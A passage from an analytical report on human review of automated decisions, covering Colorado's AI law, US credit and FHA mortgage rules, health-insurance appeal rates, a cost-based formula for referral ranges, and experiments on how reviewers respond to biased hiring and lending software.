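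Cost will be a weak excuse if few people ask for review. If a retailer rejects 10,000 applicants a year and about a hundred request review, the relevant cost is that of reviewing the hundred, even if reviewing all 10,000 would be too expensive. A lack of staff is a more troubling excuse because the company controls its own staffing. An employer that never trained any reviewers could truthfully say that it had none, and the attorney general would have to ask why it hadn't trained any.

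The Colorado Department of Law (2026) presented its August draft as clarifying when a review is meaningful and when it is commercially reasonable. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the draft reversed the presumption for severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs. That is sensible because a company's costs should count for less when a mistake would do lasting damage, though the reversal would probably not have helped someone refused a car loan.

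Lawyers disagree about what Colorado's law requires of lenders. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists lenders that comply with federal credit law among the statute's exemptions. The statute itself is narrower. It allows a federal notice to replace the state notice if it also meets the state's requirements, but this provision covers only notices and disclosures. A bank that sends such a notice therefore still appears to owe the applicant a review if she asks for one. The National Law Review likewise describes the duty as applying to loan servicers and debt collectors.

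### Reasons and corrections under US federal law

US federal credit law entitles a refused borrower to reasons and a way to correct her credit file, but gives her no general right to human review. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender normally has to notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. It must give the specific reasons for a refusal or tell her she can ask for them. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell her she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. The agency generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute. These duties apply whether a person or a model made the decision.

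For the woman with the merged file, this may work better than a review by the bank. She would see the stranger's debts in her report and could have the agency remove them, which would help her with every other lender too. But the bank would not have to reopen her application, so she would need to apply again.

Correcting the data doesn't help when the data are accurate but the model's conclusion is wrong. Suppose another applicant has little credit history because she worked abroad for five years. Her file contains no error to dispute. In Europe she could explain her situation to a person at the bank, who might accept her foreign bank statements. In most of the US, the bank decides whether anyone there will listen to her explanation.

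### How often people appeal against health insurers

Some of the largest counts of review requests come from US health insurance, where insurers must report appeals to the government. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not software made them, so they show how people use a right to review, not how well automated systems perform.

*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, analyses plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal website for people who buy their own insurance. In 2024 the insurers refused about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these refusals, or about 0.3 per cent. The insurers upheld 66 per cent of the appealed refusals, so they reversed about one in a thousand of all refusals on appeal.

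The appeal rate for denied claims in ACA Marketplace plans has been very low for years. In 2021 it was below 0.2 per cent, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021*.

Counting claims rather than people makes patients seem less likely to appeal than they are. One patient can have many refused claims, some of them small or duplicates. Only 5 per cent of the reasons insurers gave for refusals concerned medical necessity, while 25 per cent were administrative. If a clinic corrects a misspelled name and the insurer then pays the claim, KFF's figures do not count the claim as refused. Surveys of people find a higher appeal rate, but it is still low. In 2023, one in ten insured adults who had had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal.

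Health insurers already have to explain in their refusal notices how to appeal. Some patients who lose an appeal to their insurer can take the case to an independent reviewer, yet in KFF's 2023 survey only 34 per cent of people with marketplace insurance knew of this right. In 2024 about 4 per cent of those who lost their first appeal went on to an independent review. Europe's new notices to refused borrowers may therefore raise the number of requests for review by less than their drafters hope.

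The figures for Medicare Advantage are much more encouraging. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that plans refused 4.1 million requests to approve treatment, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of these refusals, up from 7.5 per cent in 2019, and the plans wholly or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the refusals that were appealed. That makes about 380,000 reversals, or 9 per cent of all refusals.

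Part of the difference probably comes from what is at stake. Medicare Advantage patients are usually appealing for expensive treatment they have not yet had, and their doctors have good reason to help. The HealthCare.gov figures cover only claims for care already received, not refusals of prior authorisation.

The high change rate does not mean that four-fifths of all refusals were wrong, because people who appeal may have stronger cases, better records or a more persistent doctor than those who give up. KFF also notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the plan received later, so the first decision could have been reasonable at the time. However, a clinician should already have reviewed any refusal based on medical necessity, so some of the reversals may reflect a poor first review.

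Results also vary widely between insurers. Patients appealed 1.6 per cent of refusals by Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, and 19.9 per cent of those by CVS Health. Centene reversed 95.5 per cent of the refusals that patients appealed, while Kaiser reversed 51 per cent. An insurer that quickly refuses incomplete requests and then approves them on appeal will reverse a high share of its refusals, even if its reviewers are no better than other insurers'.

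The health department's inspector general had earlier found that 13 per cent of such refusals were of requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. If the same share held in 2024, about 530,000 refusals were wrong. Even if each of the 380,000 reversals corrected one of these mistakes, about 150,000 would have remained uncorrected.

### A thousand refusals

Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 loan applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Ten applicants (1 per cent) appeal, and the reviewer reverses five of those refusals. At least 95 of the 100 mistakes still stand, and more than 95 do if any of the five reversed refusals were correct.

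Even a perfect reviewer could correct no more than ten mistakes, because she would see only ten files. The bank could still cite a change rate of 50 per cent as proof that its reviewers are independent, and it might well be right.

The table applies the health insurers' rates to the same 1,000 refusals, again assuming that 100 are wrong.

| Rates used | Appeals | Reversals | Wrong refusals that stand, at least |
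|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov plans, 2024 | 3 | 1 | 99 |
| The bank in the example | 10 | 5 | 95 |
| Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 115 | 93 | 7 |

The last row is an unlikely best case, because nearly everyone who appeals successfully would have to be someone the bank wrongly refused. Still, the gap between the rows shows how much depends on how many people ask. A bank is likely to be closer to the first two rows, since few loan applicants have a professional to argue for them the way a doctor can for a patient.

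### The case for leaving it to the person

The best argument for review on request is that it leaves reviewers enough time to do the job properly. If ten of 1,000 refused applicants ask for a review, and each file takes half an hour, the bank needs five hours instead of the 500 it would take to review them all. A bank that has to review every refusal may spend only a few seconds on each, as Cigna did, while an underwriter with ten files has time to phone the credit agency.

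Review on request also respects people's choices. Someone with a better offer elsewhere may not want a bank employee to read through her finances. In the Dutch survey, 20 per cent of those who did not complain thought the matter was not serious enough, and a compulsory review would have done little for them. But larger shares did not know that they could complain, or where to complain, so the organisation cannot infer from their silence what they wanted.

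Another argument for review on request is that the people who ask for it are those with grounds to challenge the decision. The Medicare Advantage figures partly support this, since most appeals succeed, perhaps often because the patient or doctor supplied a missing document. But people can supply missing information only if they know what is missing. The woman with the merged file has an excellent case, but she may assume the bank thought her income was too low. A job applicant who never sees his score is in a similar position. Review on request works best for people who have first received a specific explanation.

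One successful request could help many other applicants. If the underwriter discovers that the agency has been merging the files of people with the same name, the bank could check its other refusals for the same error. None of the review rights described here requires this, and the bank has little commercial reason to look for more mistakes once it has dealt with the complaint.

A lender could increase requests by adding a box to the refusal message for applicants to tick if they want a person to review their case. This would leave the choice to them and remove most of the effort. It would also raise the cost of review, since the lender would have perhaps several hundred files to review instead of ten. In Europe the lender would have to bear that cost, but in Colorado it could cite the cost as a reason to refuse reviews, an excuse that would get stronger as more people asked for them.

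## Review when a credit score falls in a set range

Borrowers who have to ask for a review after being refused often never get one. A lender can avoid this problem by setting a referral range, so that applications with middling scores automatically go to an underwriter. Nobody has to complain or prove how much the software influenced an employee, but the right range is difficult to choose.

### Traffic lights in German banks

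German banks set such ranges themselves. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied how these banks decide on consumer loans of up to about €1 million. The researchers, most of them at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders.

The bank's system combines its own data, such as the applicant's income and account history, with an outside credit score, usually from SCHUFA. It then shows the front-desk employee a coloured light. Green means she should generally approve the loan, and red means she should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, so she contacts a risk analyst, who considers additional criteria and can decide largely independently of the system.

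According to HIIG's research summary *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), front-desk staff have no authority to decide clear cases. A red refusal may therefore count as solely automated even if an employee tells the customer, because the employee can't change the decision.

The systems in the study follow if-then rules approved by management and do not use machine learning. A yellow light appears when an application meets conditions that managers set in advance. If they did not foresee a situation, the system may show a red light rather than a yellow one. One adviser described a man about to retire whose severance payment was large enough to support him until his pension started ten months later. The system would treat him as having no income and recommend refusal every time.

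Another adviser had assumed that the bank could not give a mortgage to parents on parental leave, until a colleague told him to process the application manually. Employees recognised, without being prompted by a yellow light, that these applicants needed individual treatment. An online applicant may not have an employee to notice this, and one interviewee complained that online forms have no free text field for explaining an unusual situation.

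Employees' discretion can also hurt applicants. An adviser recalled colleagues in the credit department turning down a sound business customer because the bank had once had a default in the same sector.

The study explains the process well but gives no figures for how many applications get a yellow light or how analysts decide them, so readers can't calculate reach or a change rate from it. Many interviewees praised human expertise, but those who worked for lenders were partly judging their own profession.

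### The FHA's scorecard

US mortgage lenders have used numerical triggers for longer, and their use is better documented. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures private lenders against losses when borrowers default. Many borrowers with FHA-insured loans have low incomes or are buying their first home. Lenders that want the insurance must follow the FHA's rules on who reviews an application.

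Since 2004 those rules have relied on a scoring program called TOTAL. *Mortgage Financing* (2006), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes how it works. The lender enters details such as the applicant's debts and the loan size, and TOTAL returns either "accept" or "refer". An accepted loan needs less paperwork, but further credit checks can change the result to "refer". A referred loan goes to the lender's underwriter, who approves or rejects it.

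TOTAL can therefore accept an application or refer it for human review, but it cannot reject one. HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard* adds that a lender may not accept or deny a loan based solely on the program's assessment. In 2006 TOTAL accepted 65 to 70 per cent of applications, so at least 30 per cent were referred for human review. The share was much higher among applicants with poor scores, because the program could not reject them.

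### The rule on scores below 620

In 2013 the FHA added a trigger that could override TOTAL. HUD's *Manual Underwriting for Loans with Decision Credit Score Below 620*, a letter to lenders dated 31 January, required an underwriter to review every loan where the borrower had a credit score below 620 and a debt-to-income ratio above 43 per cent. This ratio is the share of the borrower's income that goes on housing payments and other regular debts.

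The rule applied to cases opened from 1 April 2013. If TOTAL returned "accept" for such a loan, the lender had to change the result to "refer". A borrower with a score of 610 and a ratio of 40 per cent could still be accepted automatically, as could one with a score of 630 and a ratio of 45 per cent.

An underwriter who approved a referred loan had to sign the form and enter her own identification code instead of the software's. If she allowed a higher debt ratio than usual, she also had to document her reasons. These requirements showed who was responsible for the approval, but a signature can be weak evidence of how carefully someone reviewed a case, as Cigna's batch refusals show.

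HUD withdrew the rule on 22 August 2016 by revising the user guide for TOTAL, according to LexBlog. FHA (2019) partly reversed this change, announcing on 14 March that from 18 March TOTAL would refer more loans that combined several risks. The average credit score of FHA borrowers had fallen to 670, the lowest since 2008, and almost a quarter of FHA loans for house purchases went to people with debt ratios above 50 per cent. The agency said that ending the 2013 rule had contributed to the growth in risky loans.

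The 2019 notice did not state the new thresholds, so borrowers could no longer look them up. The trigger was still fixed in advance, but a lender could learn that a loan needed manual underwriting only by running it through TOTAL.

### Borrowing just inside the line

The best evidence on the 2013 rule comes from its removal. Gao, Yi and Zhang, in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, used data on nearly all FHA-insured mortgages to compare loans from the year before August 2016 with loans from the year after. They explain that the rule had little effect at first because lenders were already making few loans to people with scores below 620. In August 2015 the FHA changed how it evaluated lenders, which made such loans more feasible.

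While the rule was in force, the number of loans to these borrowers rose sharply at a debt ratio of 43 per cent and dropped at 44, a pattern economists call bunching. Suppose a woman earns $5,000 a month and wants a mortgage that would bring her debt payments to $2,200, or 44 per cent of her income. Her application would need manual underwriting, which can take several weeks. She can avoid it by borrowing slightly less, or by reporting another $120 of monthly income, such as a bonus she had planned to leave out.

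Borrowing less slightly lowers her risk of default, but reporting the bonus changes only her paperwork. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some borrowers may have adjusted their reported income in this way. In both cases, the trigger misses an applicant almost identical to those it sends for review.

Before the rule ended in August 2016, 8 to 9 per cent of loans to people with scores below 620 had debt ratios above its 43 per cent threshold. The share rose to 23 per cent within two months and to nearly 37 per cent within five. It did not change abruptly for borrowers with higher scores.

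To measure the new lending, the researchers estimated what lending would have looked like if the rule had stayed. They started with how loans to low-scoring borrowers had been spread across debt ratios before the change, then added the shift among high-scoring borrowers over the same period. To make the two groups comparable, they scaled each by its number of loans with ratios below 35 per cent, which the change had barely affected. By this measure, ending the rule increased the number of loans to people with scores below 620 by 10.3 per cent.

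An unpublished threshold, like the one the FHA adopted in 2019, makes bunching harder, but a borrower planning honestly also can't tell whether a slightly smaller loan would save her weeks of waiting.

### More approvals at the same level of risk

Lenders also rejected fewer of the affected applicants, so extra applications explain only part of the increase in loans. The drop in rejections is less certain than the increase in loans, because the public data on rejections did not include credit scores or debt ratios, so the researchers had to estimate them.

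If underwriters had been picking out the safer borrowers, ending compulsory review should have increased defaults. Gao and colleagues found that about 14 per cent of borrowers with low scores and high debts fell at least 90 days behind on their payments within two years, and that this rate did not rise significantly after the change. They found the same result in counties where unemployment grew most, and when they followed the loans for up to five years.

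The FHA's 2019 complaint is consistent with this finding, because lenders made many more risky loans, but each was about as risky as similar earlier loans. The researchers estimate that the change increased total FHA lending by 1.10 per cent and raised the average delinquency rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, or 1.61 per cent of its previous level.

Referral also subjected the borrower to stricter limits, so the underwriters' judgement was not necessarily worthless. *Final Underwriting Decision (Manual)* (2016), a section of the FHA's handbook, set a normal maximum debt ratio of 43 per cent for manually underwritten loans. An underwriter could go up to 50 per cent if the borrower had two compensating factors, such as cash reserves. If the borrower's score was below 580, the underwriter could not normally exceed 43 per cent.

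For someone with a score of 570 and a debt ratio of 48 per cent, referral to an underwriter therefore amounted to a refusal, because the underwriter had no power to approve the loan. After August 2016, TOTAL could accept the same application. The study thus compares software with underwriters who had to follow tighter rules, and it cannot show how well the underwriters would have done with more freedom.

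Lenders may also have been afraid to approve referred loans. If a borrower defaulted, the FHA could examine the file and hold the lender liable for underwriting mistakes, whereas an approval by the FHA's own program was easier to defend. Consistent with this, lending to people with low scores grew by 16 per cent at banks, which probably worry more about regulators, and by 11 per cent at other lenders. A shortage of underwriters is a less likely cause, because lending grew more where lenders were less busy.

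The FHA's trigger made mortgages more expensive to approve, so some people who could have repaid one probably never got it. A real duty to review at Cigna would have had the opposite effect, leading the insurer to pay more claims because refusing them would have been more expensive.

Some borrowers gained more than others when the rule ended. Lending grew by about 11 per cent among white and Hispanic borrowers with low scores, but by only 1.4 per cent among Black borrowers, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. It grew by 13.6 per cent among those with above-average incomes for their area and by 3.8 per cent among the rest. The researchers attribute most of the racial gap to differences in demand for loans and about a third to lenders' decisions.

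The effects of the 2019 tightening are less clear. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Higher Risk Loans in Peril Under FHA's Revised Policy* reported that analysts expected many of the newly referred loans would not get insurance. Gao and colleagues found only a small effect on the number of loans to borrowers the 2013 rule had covered.

### How wide the range should be

A lender can choose a referral range by comparing the cost of a review with the cost of the mistakes it prevents. The engineer C. K. Chow published the basic rule in 1970 for machines that recognise patterns. He showed that a machine should leave a case undecided when the expected loss from its best guess is greater than the loss from passing the case on.

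For a loan, let *p* be the probability that the applicant defaults, *G* the bank's gain if she repays and *L* its loss if she does not. If the software approves her, the expected cost of error is *pL*. If it refuses her, the bank loses the gain it would have made if she had repaid, so the expected cost is (1−*p*)*G*. The best automatic decision is the cheaper of the two, and its expected cost is the smaller amount:

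min(*pL*, (1−*p*)*G*)

A review does not remove all of this cost, since reviewers also make mistakes. Let *r* be the share of it that a review removes on balance, after subtracting the errors that the reviewer introduces, and let *c* be the cost of the review. The bank should refer the application when

*r* × min(*pL*, (1−*p*)*G*) > *c*

Suppose the bank gains €500 when a borrower repays a loan, loses €5,000 when one defaults, and spends €60 on each review. If reviewers remove 30 per cent of the expected cost of error, a review is worthwhile when that cost exceeds €60 ÷ 0.30, or €200. The expected cost of wrongly approving a loan reaches €200 at a default probability of 4 per cent, because 4 per cent of €5,000 is €200. The expected cost of wrongly refusing one falls to €200 at a default probability of 60 per cent, because the bank then gives up a 40 per cent chance of earning €500. The referral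 range therefore runs from 4 to 60 per cent.

| Default probability | Best automatic decision | Expected cost of error | Saved by review if *r* = 0.30 | Saved by review if *r* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Approve | €100 | €30 | €15 |
| 4% | Approve | €200 | €60 | €30 |
| 8% | Approve | €400 | €120 | €60 |
| 9.1% | Either | €455 | €136 | €68 |
| 20% | Refuse | €400 | €120 | €60 |
| 60% | Refuse | €200 | €60 | €30 |
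| 80% | Refuse | €100 | €30 | €15 |

If reviewers remove only 15 per cent of the cost of error, the range worth reviewing shrinks to default probabilities between 8 and 20 per cent. The cost of error peaks at about €455, when the default probability is 9.1 per cent and approving costs as much as refusing. If *r*, the share of that cost that reviewers remove, is below about 0.13, even these applications do not justify a €60 review, and the bank would do better to let the software decide every application.

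A default costs this bank ten times as much as a repaid loan earns, so an applicant with a 50 per cent probability of default is an easy refusal, not one of the most doubtful cases. Having the less effective reviewers check her application would cost €60 and save €37.50.

The width of the range depends heavily on the quality of the reviewers, which a bank may not know. Field studies of loan officers' judgement are attempts to measure this quality. The FHA results suggest that *r* was low for borrowers with scores below 620, although the stricter limits on referred loans make this uncertain. Gao and colleagues' model has a similar condition: a lender pays for manual underwriting only if the profit it expects from the extra information covers the cost.

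The formula also includes only the bank's losses. A wrongly refused applicant may have to borrow at a higher rate or go without a car she needs for work. If a wrongful refusal costs her €1,000 on top of the €500 the bank loses, the upper end of the range rises from 60 to about 87 per cent when *r* is 0.30. A law that adopted banks' referral ranges would therefore give too little protection to people with poor scores. This is an argument for the FHA's approach of not letting the program refuse applicants.

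### When the probabilities are wrong

The calculation works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 10 per cent of applicants with a predicted default probability of 10 per cent do default. Suppose the bank reviews applicants with predicted probabilities from 4 to 60 per cent, but its model predicts half the true probability for everyone. The software will approve people whose true probability is between 4 and 8 per cent, although their applications are worth reviewing. It will also refer everyone whose true probability is above 8 per cent, including those above 60 per cent, whom the bank should refuse without spending €60 on a review.

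This model still ranks applicants correctly, so checking only whether riskier people get worse scores would not reveal the problem. FHA officials told GAO that they intended TOTAL only to rank applications by risk, and their tests on loans from the 1990s showed that it still separated good loans from bad ones. Correct ranking is enough for sending the riskiest third of applications to underwriters, but not for working out which reviews are worth their cost.

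A well-calibrated score can become misleading as borrowers change. The FHA built TOTAL from loans it had insured in 1992, so the data were 12 years old when lenders began to use the program. By then borrowers generally had lower credit scores, and more of them relied on outside help with the down payment. Loans with such help had higher default rates, but TOTAL did not factor in the source of the down payment, so it could underestimate these applicants' risk and accept them automatically.

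The data also included only loans that the FHA had agreed to insure. GAO warned that the program might be less effective for applicants with poorer credit, since similar applicants had often been rejected and left no record of whether they would have repaid. A referral range matters most for these applicants. Referral can partly solve the problem, because when underwriters approve some of the referred applicants, the lender learns how often such people repay and can use the results to improve the score.

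Even with recent data, a fixed range of scores can represent different probabilities of default in good and bad times. HUD leaves economic conditions out of TOTAL's scoring because restricting FHA credit during a recession could make the recession worse. This policy is reasonable, but if a recession doubled everyone's risk, applicants with a 3 per cent probability of default would rise to 6 per cent and belong in the bank's referral range. Their scores would not change, so the software would still approve them.

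### Mistakes at confident scores

Even a well calibrated score gives some people the wrong result. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have a predicted default probability of 80 per cent. If the prediction is accurate, 200 of them would repay, and refusing them all costs the bank €100,000. Reviewing all 1,000 files would cost €60,000 but, with *r* at 0.30, save only €30,000, so the bank has no financial reason to look for the 200.

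However, the formula assumes that reviewers are equally good at finding every kind of mistake. An underwriter may struggle to predict which of two ordinary applicants will lose their job next year, but she can quickly spot a merged credit file or see that a man with a large severance payment can afford his instalments. These mistakes are easy to correct, but they often produce a score far outside the referral range.

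A second trigger, for files with conflicting records, can find some refused applicants who would repay but fall outside the referral range, and it can save the bank money. Suppose it picks out 50 of the 1,000 refused applicants, all outside the range, and half of them would repay. Refusing each of the 50 has an expected cost of €250. If reviewers can remove 60 per cent of that cost because the errors are easy to see, each review saves €150. The 50 reviews then save €7,500 and cost €3,000.

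## What reviewers do with the cases they receive

Human review improves accuracy only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce, regardless of what triggered the review. Studies of hiring and lending have found both improvements and declines in accuracy.

### The break-even point

Suppose a share *e* of the software's outputs is wrong. Reviewers correct a share *d* of the wrong outputs and spoil a share *f* of the right ones. The net effect per decision is then:

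*ed* − (1−*e*)*f*

If a bank's reviewers check 1,000 decisions and 100 of them are wrong, the error rate *e* is 10 per cent. Reviewers who correct 30 per cent of the wrong decisions (*d*) remove 30 errors. If they also wrongly overturn 1 per cent of the 900 right decisions (*f*), they introduce 9 errors, so the total falls by 21. If they overturn 5 per cent, they introduce 45 errors and the total rises by 15. Review adds more errors than it removes when *f* exceeds *ed*/(1−*e*), which is about 3.3 per cent here.

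| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors corrected per 1,000 decisions if *d* = 30% | Review does harm if *f* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 30 | 3.3% |
| 30% | 90 | 12.9% |

The more accurate the program, the smaller the share of right outputs reviewers can spoil before review adds more errors than it removes. Reviewers who correct 30 per cent of wrong outputs and spoil 1 per cent of right ones reduce total errors if the program errs 10 per cent of the time, but slightly increase them if it errs 2 per cent of the time. A trigger that selects doubtful cases, as a referral range is meant to, helps because the program errs more often in those cases.

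A bank can't tell from the change rate alone whether review is making its decisions more accurate. In the first example, the reviewers changed 39 decisions and removed a net 21 errors. If they had corrected 10 decisions and spoiled 29, the change rate would still be 3.9 per cent, but they would have added a net 19 errors. For yes-or-no decisions, review improves accuracy only when more than half of the changes are corrections.

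The formula also counts every error equally. Because it is hard to establish which decisions were right, studies of hiring and lending usually measure something easier, such as how long a new employee stays, whether a borrower pays on time or how many women a recruiter contacts. Their results therefore give only indirect evidence about *d* and *f*.

### Professionals advised by a discriminatory system

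The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a system that discriminates. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 1,411 people working in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy and asked them to choose whom to hire or lend to.

The applicants were real people who had already completed two tasks. For the hiring scenario, they had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending scenario, they had received a loan in game money that tripled in value, and had decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train a "fair" system, which ignored gender and nationality, and a "generic" one, which used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

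Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair, earning more if the chosen applicant had done well. About a third of the professionals had no AI advice, a third saw the fair system's grades and a third saw the generic system's. The grades came with an explanation of how much each characteristic had counted. The researchers warned those who saw the generic system's grades that relying on them could lead to discrimination.

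The warning made little difference. A conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that participants followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory one. They followed neither closely, choosing the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time even when the grades differed by two points. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the system.

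The advice nevertheless changed whom participants chose. Without AI, they favoured women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair system, and those who used the generic system favoured men. The fair system did not remove bias by nationality, and participants' own preferences affected their choices as much with AI as without it.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion (a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement) rather than automation bias. But people who ignore most of a system's advice can still pass on its bias. If the advice changes one choice in twenty and always favours men, nobody will notice the effect in a single case, but it will add up over thousands of applicants.

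The 13 volunteers in follow-up interviews saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A bank that expects its underwriters to correct its software probably has to tell them that this is part of their job.

The experiment is large and randomised, but its task, adding up numbers, is a poor proxy for a real job. A recruiter may judge real candidates better because she has some experience of who does well in the post.

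### Online participants and biased recommendations

Participants relied on AI much more heavily in a University of Washington experiment. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited online. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Two of the four qualified candidates were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, so anyone who chose three qualified candidates had to choose two from one group and one from the other.

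The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. They based the moderate bias on how three language models had ranked similar résumés, and added an extreme version that recommended candidates from only one group. These are the results for well-paid jobs:

| AI recommendations | How often they favoured White candidates | Probability that participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
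| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Extreme bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied the moderate bias almost exactly. Those who said the recommendations were of poor quality still changed their choices under some conditions, so a reviewer's own account is weak evidence of how much she relied on a score. This is a problem for laws such as New York's, which leave employers to judge how much their software counts in a decision.

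The study shows that the AI's recommendations influenced participants, but not that they led to worse choices. The qualified candidates were equally good by design, so following the AI did not lower the quality of the choice, and its recommendation was a natural way to break a tie. A recruiter comparing a strong candidate with a weak one has more reason to disagree with the AI. The participants were also not recruiters, received a flat payment of $8.65 and may not have read very carefully. The researchers excluded the 15 per cent of the original 2,300 trials in which participants picked the unqualified candidate, as well as some trials affected by an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526.

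According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson chose this setup because it is the most common. In a survey she cites, 80 per cent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected applicants only after human review, though the UK inquiry into recruitment suggests that some of them were mistaken.

The European professionals largely ignored the AI, while the American participants mostly copied it. The professionals could earn more by choosing well, had relevant work experience, saw explanations and compared applicants who really differed. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and the experiments don't separate their effects. Neither study alone shows that people generally defer to machines or resist them.

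### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, software recommends 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters can check this list and then search for more people, or skip it and only search. They do not see candidates' names, photos or gender.

The study covers 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. It reports the selection rate for women divided by the rate for men, so a ratio below 1 means that women are underrepresented. If Jobindex had contacted the top recommendations, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 when recruiters skipped the list and 0.85 when they checked it and then searched.

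However, recruiters decided when to check the list, partly according to the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. They may have checked it more often for vacancies where parity was easier to reach. Comparing candidates within the checked vacancies avoids this problem. In those vacancies, the software's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71, and the candidates recruiters contacted from its list had a ratio of 0.79. This is reasonably good evidence that the recruiters reduced the software's gender bias, although they did not remove it.

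The highest ratio, 0.88, came from the searches that recruiters made after checking the list. Much of the improvement at Jobindex came from people the software had not recommended, and a reviewer who saw only a shortlist could not have added them. Most rules on human review are written for someone who approves or rejects what the software proposes.

Gender parity is not the same as accuracy. Jobindex does not know who gets hired, only how many candidates respond positively to being contacted, and that rate was not lower for vacancies with better parity. Kaya works for Jobindex, and the findings come from one company in one country.

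### Managers who overrode a hiring test

When reviewers know more than the software, their overrides should improve decisions. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) tested whether this happened at 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to use the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people.

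The test was informative, since Hoffman and colleagues estimated in an early version of the study that testing lengthened employees' time in the job by about 15 per cent. Longer stays mattered to the firms because half of new employees left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant, such as a yellow, while a higher-rated one, such as a green, was not hired. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar ratings. Among the firms that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that exceptions went with higher output, which would have suggested that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers. They conclude that managers often overrode the test because they were biased or mistaken, and not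 only because they knew more.

The firms did not randomly give some managers more discretion than others. The data also leave out job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down looks as if she had ignored the test. The researchers tried to limit both problems but could not eliminate them. The result also describes managers' averages, so even a manager who made too many exceptions may have been right about some of them.

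### Lenders who could adjust a credit model

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with 428 companies that let business customers pay later. The companies used a credit platform whose model recommended how much credit to give each customer. Half of the companies received a slider for raising or lowering the recommended amount, and the other half continued to rely mainly on the model.

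The lenders with the slider ended up with customers who paid better and had better credit scores. But the two groups' results differed only for very opaque private firms, which had no public accounts or social media presence. Lenders had presumably learned things from dealing with these firms that were not in any data available to the model.

When several lenders competed for the same customer, discretion made credit risk worse but increased later sales. A lender may reasonably choose that trade-off, but a regulator who looked only at late payments would count it as an error.

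The experiment is stronger evidence than the hiring study because the slider was assigned at random. But it was short, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board. The experiment studied trade credit, in which lender and borrower often know each other. An underwriter at an online bank, who has never dealt with the applicant, may have no private information to add.

### Human and automated car loans

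Human underwriters did worse than software in another randomised experiment, at one of the ten largest US car lenders. *Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, found that automated underwriting earned 10.2 per cent more profit per loan than human underwriting and had a 6.8 per cent lower default rate. The experiment covered 2 million applications in 40 states, according to CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences*.

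Human underwriters and the software performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' performance fell sharply while the software's stayed fairly stable. This is a problem for referral ranges, because lenders often refer these loans to human reviewers. The result also fits the finding that defaults did not rise when the US Federal Housing Administration stopped requiring human review of risky mortgages.

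Reviewers may still be useful for hard cases despite both results. The car lender compared human underwriting with automated underwriting, but an underwriter who also sees the software's decision might do better than either alone. The contrast with trade credit suggests that two kinds of difficult case need different treatment. Software probably weighs the facts better when a loan is difficult because many known facts interact, while a person has an advantage when the file lacks an important fact that they can find.

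The hiring test, the trade credit model and the car lender's program are older systems that gave a rating, an amount or a decision. A current language model can also write a fluent explanation of why an applicant is unsuitable, which might help a reviewer find mistakes or persuade her to overlook them. A bank can't learn from these field studies which effect would be larger.

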